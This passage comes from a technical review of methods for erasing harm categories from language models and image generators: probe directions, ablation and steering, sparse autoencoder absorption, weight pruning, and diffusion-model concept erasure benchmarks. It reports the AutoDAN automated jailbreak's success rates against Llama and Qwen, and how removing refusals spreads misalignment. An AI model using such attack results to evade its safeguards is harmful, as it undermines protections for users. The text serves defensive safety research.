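The small differences that remained between the directions did not follow the meaning of the harms. Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. Their agreement score, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance, averaged 0.0003 over all layers. The researchers also listed the words that scored highest on some of the probes. The top ten words for weapons in layer 16 and the top ten for data theft in layer 19 had nine in common, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

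The probes also did badly on new data. Shah and colleagues combined them by taking the highest of the 55 scores, then tested the result on 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 65% across the layers, compared with 50% for guessing. In the earliest and latest layers, the main error was classifying harmful prompts as safe.

### Deleting the directions

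The ablation experiment used the five layers where the probes had done best on new data. The model answered 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. Shah and colleagues used MMLU, the exam of academic knowledge, to check whether ablation damaged the model's other abilities. They repeated the test on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

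| Directions deleted | Llama, % safe answers | Llama, MMLU % | Qwen, % safe answers | Qwen, MMLU % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 55 | 92 | 61 |
| All 55 | 91 | 51 | 94 | 63 |
| Dominant one only | 91 | 60 | 92 | 62 |

Two more safe answers out of 100 could easily be chance, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from either ablation. The MMLU scores are also hard to interpret. Deleting all 55 directions from Llama lowered the score by four points, while deleting the dominant one raised it by five, and it is not obvious why removing a harm direction would raise the score. The two ablations gave the same safety score on Llama, as one would expect if the 55 directions were nearly the same or if neither ablation did anything.

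The effect may be weak partly because Llama already gave 89 safe answers, which left little to improve. The directions also come from prompts, so they track how harmful a request is. A model may need that information to refuse, and deleting it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to answer.

Shah and colleagues favour the explanation that the rest of the hidden state still contains the information. After ablating each probe's direction, they trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were about 87% accurate, compared with 90% for the originals. They also agreed closely with one another, so there was a second shared direction, perpendicular to the first. A developer who removes one direction per component may therefore remove only one of several copies of the information.

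Steering had a larger effect. At the best setting, subtracting the dominant direction made 100% of Llama's answers safe, with a small loss on MMLU. AutoDAN, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until the model complies, succeeded 94% of the time on Llama without steering and 50% with it. On Qwen, the attack always succeeded, with or without steering. Shah and colleagues do not compare these results with equally strong steering along a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the gain on Llama depends on the direction used. Steering pushes the model away from harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

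### Harm or writing style?

The probes learned what harm is by contrast with Alpaca, and Alpaca differs from CatQA in more than harmfulness. One collection consists of questions about wrongdoing, the other of everyday tasks. Write the average hidden state for subcategory k as h + dₖ, where h is common to all of CatQA and dₖ is specific to the subcategory, and write the average for the safe prompts as s. A probe's direction is then roughly

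wₖ ≈ (h − s) + dₖ

The first part is the same for all 55 probes and contains whatever sets CatQA apart from Alpaca, including sentence form, length and vocabulary. It will hold 95% of the energy if its squared length is 19 times the average squared length of the dₖ. So a single dominant direction could appear even if the model had no general concept of harm.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to suspect that such probes respond to style. Wang and colleagues trained probes on several collections of harmful prompts, again using Alpaca for the safe prompts, and one of the models they probed was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". On one collection, the Llama probe classified 99.5% of the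 original prompts correctly but recognised only 20.6% of the rewrites as harmless. When they paraphrased the same harmless content into a different sentence form, the probe recognised 96% as harmless. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to the model's internals, did almost as well as the probes on the original test.

Wang and colleagues' evidence on the 55 directions is indirect, because they did not use CatQA and they read the last token of the last layer, whereas Shah and colleagues used every token and the attention outputs of all layers. Still, the evidence is consistent with the 65% accuracy on new data and the odd lists of top-scoring words. It also weakens the inference from the retrained probes. Sentence form, length and topic affect a hidden state in many ways, so a new probe could reach 87% by detecting another feature of style.

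However, using the same harmless prompts does not always make directions coincide. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of prompt that a model should decline, comparing most kinds with the same pool of harmless prompts. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they coincide. The prompts came from four benchmarks and included requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, so they were more varied than those of Shah and colleagues, which were uniform on both sides of the contrast.

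### Comparing prompts that differ only in harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, removed much of the stylistic difference by writing the prompts in pairs. One harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis at scale in a hidden indoor operation, and its harmless partner asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They made 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 drawn about evenly from all 11. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

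For each category they took the average hidden state of the harmful prompts and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. This gives a category vector v_c in each layer. The mixed set gives a general harm vector v_g in the same way. They then removed the general part from each category vector by the projection formula:

residual = v_c − ((v_c·v_g) / (v_g·v_g)) v_g

Suppose v_c = (3, 4) and v_g = (1, 0). Then v_c·v_g = 3 and v_g·v_g = 1, so the general part is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the residual is (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). The residual is perpendicular to general harm and contains only what is particular to the category. In this example, the residual has length 4 and the general part has length 3.

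Park and colleagues tested what a residual represents by adding it to the hidden states of harmless instructions and asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If residuals carried only the topic, the answer should have stayed "no". The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence often changed it to "certainly" in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for the remaining five categories had little or no effect.

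The order of the 11 categories was nearly the same in all three models. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, were 0.97 for Gemma and Llama, 0.92 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 for Llama and Qwen. Noise would be unlikely to produce such agreement, but the prompts could explain part of it. All three models were given pairs from the same design, and the harmless prompt matches the harmful one more closely in some categories than in others. Replacing "cannabis" with "tomatoes" changes little else, while a romantic drama differs from a pornographic screenplay in much of its vocabulary.

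Recognising harm and refusing to help turned out to be separate. Adding Qwen's hate residual raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. A test that only counted refusals would therefore suggest that nothing harmful remained in that residual. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgements by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of the instructions. The ranking of residuals by how much refusal they cause was also less consistent across models, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.80.

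Two features of the design limit what the results imply about removing harm categories. Park and colleagues scaled every residual up to the length of the general harm vector, v_g, before adding it, so the results show what a direction means but not how much of an ordinary hateful prompt lies along it. Also, v_g and the residuals depend on the list of categories. CatQA counts political campaigning and tailored financial advice as harms, so "general harm" here means whatever those two have in common with child abuse and malware.

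### How a later layer can rebuild what is missing

Park and colleagues also added a residual at one layer and measured the hidden states in later layers. The residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction at the layer where they added it, but the later states usually moved towards general harm, and by more than they did with random perpendicular directions. The effect was generally largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers.

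This can happen because each layer computes new values from the old ones. Suppose the first number in a hidden state represents general harm, the second represents hate, and the next layer adds half of the second number to the first. The state (0, 4) has no general harm in it, but it becomes (2, 4) one layer later. A model might plausibly work this way, first detecting particular signs of hate and then using those signs to classify the request as harmful.

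A developer who deletes the general harm direction in one layer may therefore find it again in the next. Shah and colleagues deleted their directions from the attention outputs of only five of Llama's 32 layers. Each layer adds its attention output to a running total called the residual stream, so the other layers could add the same information back. When Shah and colleagues deleted all 55 directions from the residual stream itself, using directions from probes trained there, the model gave 94 safe answers out of 100 instead of 91. That is only five more than the unaltered model gave. Deleting the general direction in every layer would stop the general signal from accumulating, but the model could still use the hate signal that produces it for other purposes.

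### Do general concepts contain their kinds?

Park and colleagues used subtraction to make their residuals perpendicular to the general harm direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by a different group (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), argues that language models arrange general and specific concepts at right angles on their own. If harm were arranged this way, deleting the general direction would remove the same amount from every kind of harm.

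Their argument starts from what an "animal" vector should do. Adding it to a hidden state should make the model more likely to write about an animal, without making a dog more likely relative to a parrot. This is possible only if every animal word has the same product with the vector, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Any difference between kinds of animal must then be perpendicular to it. For a general concept w and a kind z of it, the theorem is

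ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

where ℓ_w and ℓ_z are their vectors. The vectors (3, 0) for the general concept and (3, 4) for the kind satisfy it, because their difference is (0, 4). With (2, 0) for the general concept the difference would be (1, 4) and the product 2, so the theorem would fail. Subtracting a projection gives a perpendicular residual in both cases. The theorem is stronger because it also fixes how long the general vector is.

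Park, Choe and colleagues tested the theorem on 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words into kinds and subkinds. The vectors of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B largely fitted it. But the theorem covers only the model's final step, where it picks the next word, and holds only after the vector space has been transformed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method handles only concepts that are a single token, which excludes a name such as Babe Ruth.

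*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found a similar arrangement across the layers of its models. The average cosine between a general concept and a specific concept within it was about 0.72, and the difference between them was close to perpendicular to the general concept. A cosine of 0.72 means the general concept accounts for about half of the squared length of the specific one (0.72² = 0.52), so deleting "mammal" from "dog" would leave the other half in place.

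Researchers dispute how much such right angles reveal about a model. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random data, and they call the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that the right angles appeared for true pairs such as "dog" and "mammal" and disappeared when the general concepts were shuffled, so the pattern does depend on meaning. But the pattern also appeared in vectors built only from counts of which words occur together, so it does not require any special mechanism for hierarchy in the model. Some of it may be arithmetic, because if the vector for a general concept is the average of the vectors for its kinds, the products in the theorem must average to zero.

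In any case, harm fits the theorem poorly, because a question about weapons is harmful only in some contexts, whereas a dog is always a mammal.

### General features with holes

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find directions without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. Training penalises it for using many features at once. People name a feature after the texts that activate it, for instance "harmful requests". Such a feature seems like an ideal way to control a whole category, and some unlearning methods switch features off directly.

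*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that general features have unexpected gaps. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one feature responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate feature responded to "short", and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this pattern "feature absorption". When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model lost much of its evidence that the word begins with S. Switching it off no longer had this effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

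The autoencoder's penalty on using many features causes absorption. With clean features, the word "short" would activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature. If the "short" feature also includes the "starts with S" direction, that feature alone is enough, and the sum is just as accurate. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered them perfectly when they were independent, but when one occurred only together with another, the general feature stopped responding wherever the specific one was present. The researchers also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, with more of it in larger and sparser ones.

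The missing cases follow no pattern that a person would guess. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for these autoencoders, describes a feature for words that start with S, which might respond to 95% of those words and miss an arbitrary 5%. If a "harmful requests" feature had the same fault, switching it off would leave some harmful requests untouched, and a developer could not find them by looking at the texts that activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) makes this point with the same example and proposes testing how often a feature responds to new texts similar to those that activate it.

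Absorption is a fault in the autoencoder's list of features, not in the model. In the S experiment, an ordinary linear probe classified "short" correctly. Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, where the right answer is known for every word, so their rates do not apply to harm. Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design, have fewer features that completely fail to activate, but they are still prone to a milder form of absorption, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026).

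### Removing the shared part, or only the parts

In the example with v_c = (3, 4), deleting general harm leaves the residual (0, 4). For hate and adult content, Park, Jeong and colleagues found that this residual can still make a model detect harm, and that later layers can turn it back into general harm. For the five categories with weak residuals, deleting general harm might remove most of the harm signal. Deleting the residual instead leaves (3, 0) in the example, so the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer as hateful.

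A developer who follows the splitting proposal would delete the whole category vector rather than one part of it, and this also affects other categories. With a third number for fraud, hate is (3, 4, 0) and fraud is (3, 0, 4). Their dot product is 9 and the squared length of the hate vector is 25, so deleting hate subtracts 9/25 of the hate vector from fraud, leaving (1.92, −1.44, 4). This unintentionally reduces general harm in the fraud vector by 36%. Such overlap can help by weakening categories that the list omits, as may have happened with the groups left out of SPUNGE. It also means that the components are not separate, and that removing one can have side effects anywhere in the category.

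Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, saw this kind of spread when they used unlearning to remove a model's refusals, rather than its harmful output, in one narrow area. Refusals also fell in areas they had not targeted. The spread was wider when the target was a broad safety category than when it was cybersecurity, and where the internal vectors of the areas overlapped more. Adding examples from the affected areas to the retain set restored many of the lost refusals, but usually not all. This suggests that when a removal is split into components, the retain set for each component should include examples from the neighbouring ones.

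Joad and colleagues also found a mixture of shared and separate parts. Adding any of their 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. But when they deleted the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused some incomplete or impossible requests. Only deletion revealed the separate parts, so adding a direction can make a behaviour look simpler than it is.

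The best evidence for removing a shared part comes from changing weights rather than directions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero at most about one weight in 100,000, choosing weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing weights found using a single category, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about hate speech and physical harm, even though the search had excluded prompts that belonged to both categories. This goes well beyond what Shah and colleagues achieved by deleting directions, and suggests that a developer may not need a complete list of components to weaken a whole category.

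The edit mainly affected how the models responded to harmful requests. They could still recognise these requests and explain why they were harmful. They also kept most of their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. They refused more harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to ones they had learned to refuse. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the edited models still contained much of the knowledge needed to write them.

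## Erasing vehicles but not cars in image generators

Everyday objects give a clean test of whether erasing a broad category also erases its members, because people agree that a car is a vehicle, whereas they disagree about whether a bitter joke is hateful. A classifier can also recognise each object by its shape. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. After they erased "vehicle", the model still drew cars and bicycles almost as often as before. Erasing narrow concepts one after another removed more, but other experiments suggest that it can also ruin much of what the developer wanted to keep.

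### How an edit reaches a word

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The prompt influences each step through cross-attention, which converts each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, into a key and a value. The key helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect, and the value determines what it contributes there. Two weight matrices do the conversion, so changing them changes what a word makes the model draw.

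A closed-form edit calculates the new matrix directly, without training. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, give the usual objective. For a matrix W, the developer looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WCₐ‖² + ‖ΔC₀‖²

C₁ contains the embeddings of the targets, Cₐ the embeddings of their anchors (the harmless concepts that replace them), and C₀ the embeddings of the retain set. The first term makes "vehicle" produce what "object" used to produce, and the second keeps the outputs for the retained words unchanged.

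Suppose the only target is "vehicle", with embedding v, and there is no retain set. The smallest change that works then shifts a word with embedding c by (v·c)/(v·v) times as much as it shifts "vehicle". If v is (1, 0) and the embedding of "car" is (0.6, 0.8), "car" gets 60% of the shift.

Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually instead. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, summarise the common loss as

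‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(replacement)‖² + ‖ε_new(neutral) − ε_old(neutral)‖²

where ε is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture, given a prompt. As in the closed-form objective, the first term redirects the target and the second limits side damage, here by protecting a neutral prompt. In both kinds of method the developer supplies words. Nothing in either formula lists the things that count as vehicles.

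### Cars after the erasure of "vehicle"

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) from 79 everyday objects, sorted into 11 superclasses such as vehicles, animals and food. A prompt can add a size, a colour and a material to the object, with three options for each. Since each attribute can also be absent, every object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", which makes 5,056 prompts in total. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt with each model.

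The researchers tested six erasure methods. UCE and RECE are closed-form edits, ESD, SPM and AdvUnlearn train the model, and MACE combines the two approaches. The paper's limitations section, however, says that the study covers only closed-form methods. After erasing a superclass, the researchers prompted the generator for objects in that superclass and variants of those objects. They then used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each picture with the best fit among the 11 superclass names. The table gives the share of pictures that CLIP still labelled as the erased superclass.

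| Erased superclass | Before, % | After, lowest of six methods, % | After, highest of six methods, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6 | 95.4 |
| Outdoor | 91.0 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9 | 93.8 |
| Furniture | 97.0 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| Appliance | 91.0 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| Sports | 88.3 | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| Electronic | 86.0 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Accessory | 91.7 | 75.4 | 81.6 |
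| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4 | 62.2 |

Evasion exceeded 80% in six categories according to the paper's introduction, but in eight of 11 according to its results section. Counting only the categories in which all six methods stayed above 80% gives seven, and electronics came close. The larger drops for kitchen and indoor objects have no obvious explanation. In a further check of four of the methods, three visual question-answering models still detected a vehicle in 89% to 97% of the pictures.

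Testing only with the erased name would not have revealed this. Every method stopped the model from drawing food when the prompt was "food", but the prompt "a large pizza" still produced a pizza.

If an edit to "vehicle" also shifts similar words, "car" may survive because it receives only part of the shift. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* mixed a model's original and edited weights in varying proportions and found that, for many concepts, the pictures hardly changed until the edited share passed a threshold, and then the concept abruptly disappeared. A partial shift may leave "car" below its threshold. The same effect is a risk for merging, because a merge that slightly weakens an edit could bring a concept back.

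### Variants of a single object

Erasing an object worked better than erasing a superclass. On average across the erased object and its variants, the unedited model drew the object in 92.7% of tests, and the edited models still drew it in 23% (RECE) to 34% (SPM). Erasure failed more often as the prompt moved further from the erased word. For example, a model that no longer drew "a bird" could still draw "a red bird".

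Saha and colleagues list forks, beds and toasters as the easiest objects to erase, and cars, couches and teddy bears as the hardest. UCE cut the score for forks from 37.3% in the unedited model to 9.5%, and the score for teddy bears from 97.4% to 34.7%. It therefore removed 75% of the forks and 64% of the teddy bears, a much smaller gap than between the scores after erasure. The gap is still large with SPM, which removed 43% of the forks but only 12% of the teddy bears.

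### One after another, or all at once

SEE also includes an experiment close to the splitting proposal. Saha and colleagues erased the 63 variants of an object such as a couch that had attributes ("red couch", "large couch" and so on), then prompted the model for the object itself. They tried erasing all the variants in a single edit and erasing them one after another, with each edit starting from the model the previous one produced. SPUNGE, by contrast, starts every component from the original model.

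Successive erasure was clearly more effective. After the single edit, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. After the successive edits, none of the models edited with the four methods drew a teddy bear in the published examples, although those edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch. The paper shows the same pattern for chairs and dining tables.

This is encouraging for splitting, because the removal extended to the plain word "couch", which was not one of the 63 variants. But every variant contains the word "couch", so all 63 edits acted on that word. Neither the kinds of vehicle nor the components of hate share such a word. The published examples all split an object into its variants. A more relevant experiment would erase cars, buses, trains and other vehicles in turn, leave out one kind, and then test whether the model can still generate it.

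Saha and colleagues don't establish why the order matters. One possible reason is that the retain term in the closed-form objective penalises only the change made by the current edit. This limits the whole change when there is a single edit, but in a series each edit starts from the already altered weights, so the total change can keep growing.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measured such growth with two fine-tuning methods. Erasing up to 12 styles or objects one after another moved the weights steadily further from their original values, while erasing the same concepts together kept the distance nearly constant. Successive erasure moved the weights further even when both approaches used 2,100 training steps for six concepts, so extra training does not explain the difference. The successively edited models also lost the ability to draw untargeted concepts, which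 simultaneous erasure largely preserved.

The couches may therefore have disappeared partly because the model lost much else. Saha and colleagues give no score for other concepts in this experiment, so their results can't settle the matter. Wu and colleagues did measure the cost of a long series, using three of the same methods. They erased 100 objects and characters in turn from Stable Diffusion, then tested those and 100 others that they wanted to keep:

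| Method | Erased concepts still recognised, % | Other concepts still recognised, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| UCE | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| RECE | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ESD | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| CEASE | 11.8 | 71.0 |

UCE and RECE removed nearly everything, whether or not it was on the list. In the example pictures from a similar series on celebrities, both methods produced only black images or noise, even for an unrelated scene. A series of 63 edits to one object might do less damage than 100 edits to different ones, but the successive erasure that worked in SEE should be checked for this kind of damage before anyone relies on it.

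With CEASE, Wu and colleagues' own method, a long series of edits need not destroy the model. CEASE adds two constraints to the closed-form edit. One keeps the anchor's output fixed, because all the edits redirect their targets to the same word and small errors in its output would accumulate. The other compares each new change with the total of the earlier ones and, where they interfere, removes the directions that the earlier changes used most. Wu and colleagues tested CEASE only on lists of separate concepts, so it is unknown whether using it to erase 63 kinds of couch would still erase "couch" itself.

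### Which other concepts suffer

Erasing even a single concept damages others. In Saha and colleagues' example, models could no longer draw a blue chair after any of the methods had erased "blue couch". Erasing "cup" reduced the share of recognisable wine glasses from about 91% to between 41% and 48%. Across all the concepts that should have survived an erasure, the score fell from 92.2% to 66.9% with UCE, which preserved them best, and to between 53% and 58% with the other methods. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), another benchmark paper, also found that erasure made pictures of non-target concepts worse.

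Other measurements suggest much less damage. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used MACE to erase ten objects, and a classifier still recognised 92.9% of the pictures of 100 other objects, compared with about 97% before. MACE scores only 55.5% on SEE after a single erasure. Tu and colleagues chose objects that the model draws especially well and asked for them by name alone. Nearly all of SEE's prompts include attributes, and an edited model may still draw a giraffe but fail to draw a small green metallic one.

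Bui and colleagues examined which concepts are at risk. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, musical instruments and kinds of vehicle. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 to see how often a classifier still recognised it. If each concept is a point and each loss an arrow from the erased concept to the damaged one, the results form a graph:

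- Most of the damage stayed within the group. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, harmed the other dogs and left the vehicles almost intact.
- The damage was not symmetrical. Erasing A could harm B more than erasing B harmed A.
- Two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), suffered whatever the researchers erased. The original model drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others.

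The fragile pair, "bell cote" and "oboe", matters when choosing a retain set. A test on familiar objects from the same group would miss the damage to "oboe", which is unrelated to the erased concept in both meaning and name. When Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment on a newer version of Stable Diffusion, "bell cote" was fragile again, but the other fragile concept was "projector" instead of "oboe".

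Cross-attention partly explains why erasing a concept damages similar ones. Words with similar embeddings have similar keys and values, so a change that alters one word's keys and values tends to alter the others' too. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* erased the style "Abstractionism" and found more damage to styles whose embeddings were closer to it. To reduce this damage, it used a language model to list related concepts, then removed the part of each update that would affect them. This preserved neighbouring styles and objects better than limiting the size of the updates did.

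The results also depend on what replaces the target. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each target they examined, including a synonym, close relatives, a general term, unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage but failed to erase the target. The best choice was a close relative with a different appearance, such as "moving van" for "garbage truck". An unrelated replacement did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

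This advice is hard to follow when the target is a whole category. A moving van is still a vehicle, so a developer who wants to remove all vehicles has to choose a replacement from outside the category, where Bui and colleagues found more damage. But some of that damage would be welcome if the aim is to remove everything in the kitchen. Losing half of the wine glasses while erasing cups would then help, and it would raise the removal rate for unlisted components in the accounting formula.

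### Attributes that move to other objects

Erasing an object can also leave its attributes behind. Saha and colleagues prompted models for two objects, one of which had supposedly been erased. After "bench" was erased, the prompt "a wooden bench and a bird" produced a wooden bird. Across all such prompts, CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of the unedited model's pictures, and in 52.1% (UCE) to 61.1% (SPM) of pictures after erasure.

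Attention maps show how this happens. Before the edit, the word "wooden" mainly affected the part of the picture where the bench was. Without a bench, it affected the bird instead. Sizes ended up on the wrong object most often, but this already happened in 55.3% of the original pictures. Misplaced colours increased the most for three of the four methods compared, rising from 20.4% to between 45.5% and 50.1%.

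Leakage is harmless when the attribute is a material. It could matter more if a developer erased an object because of what usually comes with it, since the accompanying description would still be in the prompt, and the model could apply it to something else. SEE covers only sizes, colours and materials, because an automatic classifier can verify them.

### Erasing celebrities until "person" breaks

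Removing many narrow concepts can damage the general concept they belong to. Tu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing "a person" as they erased more celebrities, because celebrities share features that the model needs to draw people in general. When three existing methods, including MACE and SPM, were used to erase 30 concepts under "person" or "bird", the model no longer produced coherent pictures of the general concept.

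Their remedy starts by grouping the targets. They cluster concepts with similar embeddings and ask a language model to name the parent of each cluster, so that jays, macaws and bald eagles come under "bird". The members of a group then share an adapter, which is a small addition to the weights:

output = Wh + ABh

h is the embedding of the prompt, W is the original matrix, and A and B are two much smaller matrices. Before training, Tu and colleagues choose B so that Bh is approximately zero when h describes the parent. They then freeze B and train only A. The addition for "bird" stays near zero whatever values A takes, while the embedding of "macaw" has other components that A can act on. Finally, they combine the adapters of all the groups into one set of weights.

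They tested this by erasing 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content from a single model. A classifier still recognised 65.0% of pictures of other objects, compared with 50.6% with MACE, and 83.4% of pictures of other celebrities, compared with 78.5% with MACE. The erased objects appeared less often than with MACE (4.2% compared with 9.2%), but the erased celebrities appeared slightly more often (7.5% compared with 6.3%).

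Protecting the parent concepts did more to preserve them than erasing siblings as a group. When Tu and colleagues gave every concept its own adapter, the score for how well pictures of the parents matched their prompts fell only from 26.21 to 25.98, but the adapters took up four times as much storage. When they also stopped protecting the parents, the score fell to 25.19. Erasing siblings as a group therefore mainly saves storage.

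A developer removing a harm category usually wants the parent to go too, so the damage to "person" might look like a reason to expect that enough narrow erasures will remove a whole category. The other celebrities suggest otherwise. Suppose the category consists of the 130 celebrities in the experiment, and the list contains the 30 that Tu and colleagues erased. The original model drew celebrities recognisably 86.75% of the time. With MACE, that fell to 6.25% for those on the list, a removal rate of about 93%, and to 78.5% for the rest, a rate of about 10%. Overall removal is then

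R = 0.23 × 0.93 + 0.77 × 0.10 ≈ 0.29

or 29% of the category. Even the 10% may overstate how far the removal spread from one celebrity to another, since the same model had also lost 30 objects. Negation in SPUNGE appears to have spread much further, perhaps because insults against different groups often make the same kinds of claim. Each celebrity has a separate name and face, so a developer would have to list nearly all of them.

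## Erasing nudity, violence and disturbing images by keyword

Harm categories differ in how clearly a picture shows them. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 erasure methods on nudity, violence and horror, which are often called NSFW ("not safe for work"). They described each theme once with a short list of keywords and once with a longer one. The keywords serve as the theme's components. On average, violence was about as easy to erase as nudity, and the longer list helped. Horror was harder to erase, and the longer list barely helped.

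### Prompts and pictures

Chen, Chen and colleagues applied all 13 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gathered 5,637 prompts, including 4,703 from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The rest came from the message board 4chan, the image gallery Lexica and a set of templates. Three annotators labelled the 8,015 images that the unedited model generated. By majority vote, 16% showed nudity, 11% violence and 22% horror, and 42% showed at least one of the three.

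Offensive wording in a prompt did not reliably predict an unsafe picture. An automatic tool rated every 4chan prompt as highly toxic, but only 23% of the resulting pictures were unsafe. The templates were milder, yet 76% of their pictures were unsafe. Many 4chan prompts express an opinion or describe little that a picture could show. Chen, Chen and colleagues left hate and extremism out of the study because these depend on context and often have no distinctive visual signs. They counted self-harm as violence.

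### How the methods use keywords

Four of the 13 methods leave the weights alone and steer the model while it draws. Stable Diffusion normally exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes to its estimate of the noise in the picture. A negative prompt exaggerates the difference between the user's prompt and the unwanted keywords instead:

ε = ε_keywords + w(ε_prompt − ε_keywords)

With w at 7.5, this pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from the keywords. The other three are settings of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which corrects the picture when it moves towards the unwanted concept. The settings differ mainly in strength.

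Five methods change the weights and need only words: UCE, SPM, two versions of ESD, and AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back. Another four, including MACE and SalUn, also need example pictures.

The score for all of them is the erasure proportion:

(unsafe pictures before − unsafe pictures after) / unsafe pictures before

The score is negative if the edited model generates more unsafe images than the original. Most of the prompts were written by users rather than built from the keyword lists, so the score is closer to a measure of overall removal (R in the accounting formula) than of one component's removal rate.

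### Turning a theme into words

Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 13 keywords for nudity, 25 for violence and 15 for horror from moderation policies, earlier papers and prompts on Lexica. (The paper gives the total as 84, but lists 53.) They had GPT-4o write prompts with these words and looked at the images Stable Diffusion generated from them.

Some words that were unsafe in text produced harmless images. "Suicide" on its own tended to give sad images, and "dark" was not necessarily frightening. A prompt about discrimination might produce an image showing only a person's appearance. Other words fit more than one theme, such as "blood", which could appear in a horror scene without a fight. The researchers kept only the words that reliably produced the theme. Four remained for nudity ("nudity", "sex", "genitalia" and "seductive"), five for violence ("violence", "fight", "weapons", "blood"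 and "corpse") and five for horror ("horror", "disturbing", "human flesh", "exposed bone" and "distorted face").

To shorten these lists, they used one keyword at a time as a negative prompt and measured how many unsafe pictures disappeared for prompts about each of the others. The results for violence, in per cent, were:

| Prompts about | Erasing "violence" | Erasing "fight" | Erasing "corpse" | Erasing "weapons" | Erasing "blood" |
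|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100 | 60 | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| Fight | 74 | 42 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corpse | 89 | 68 | 95 | 63 | 74 |
| Weapons | 70 | 40 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
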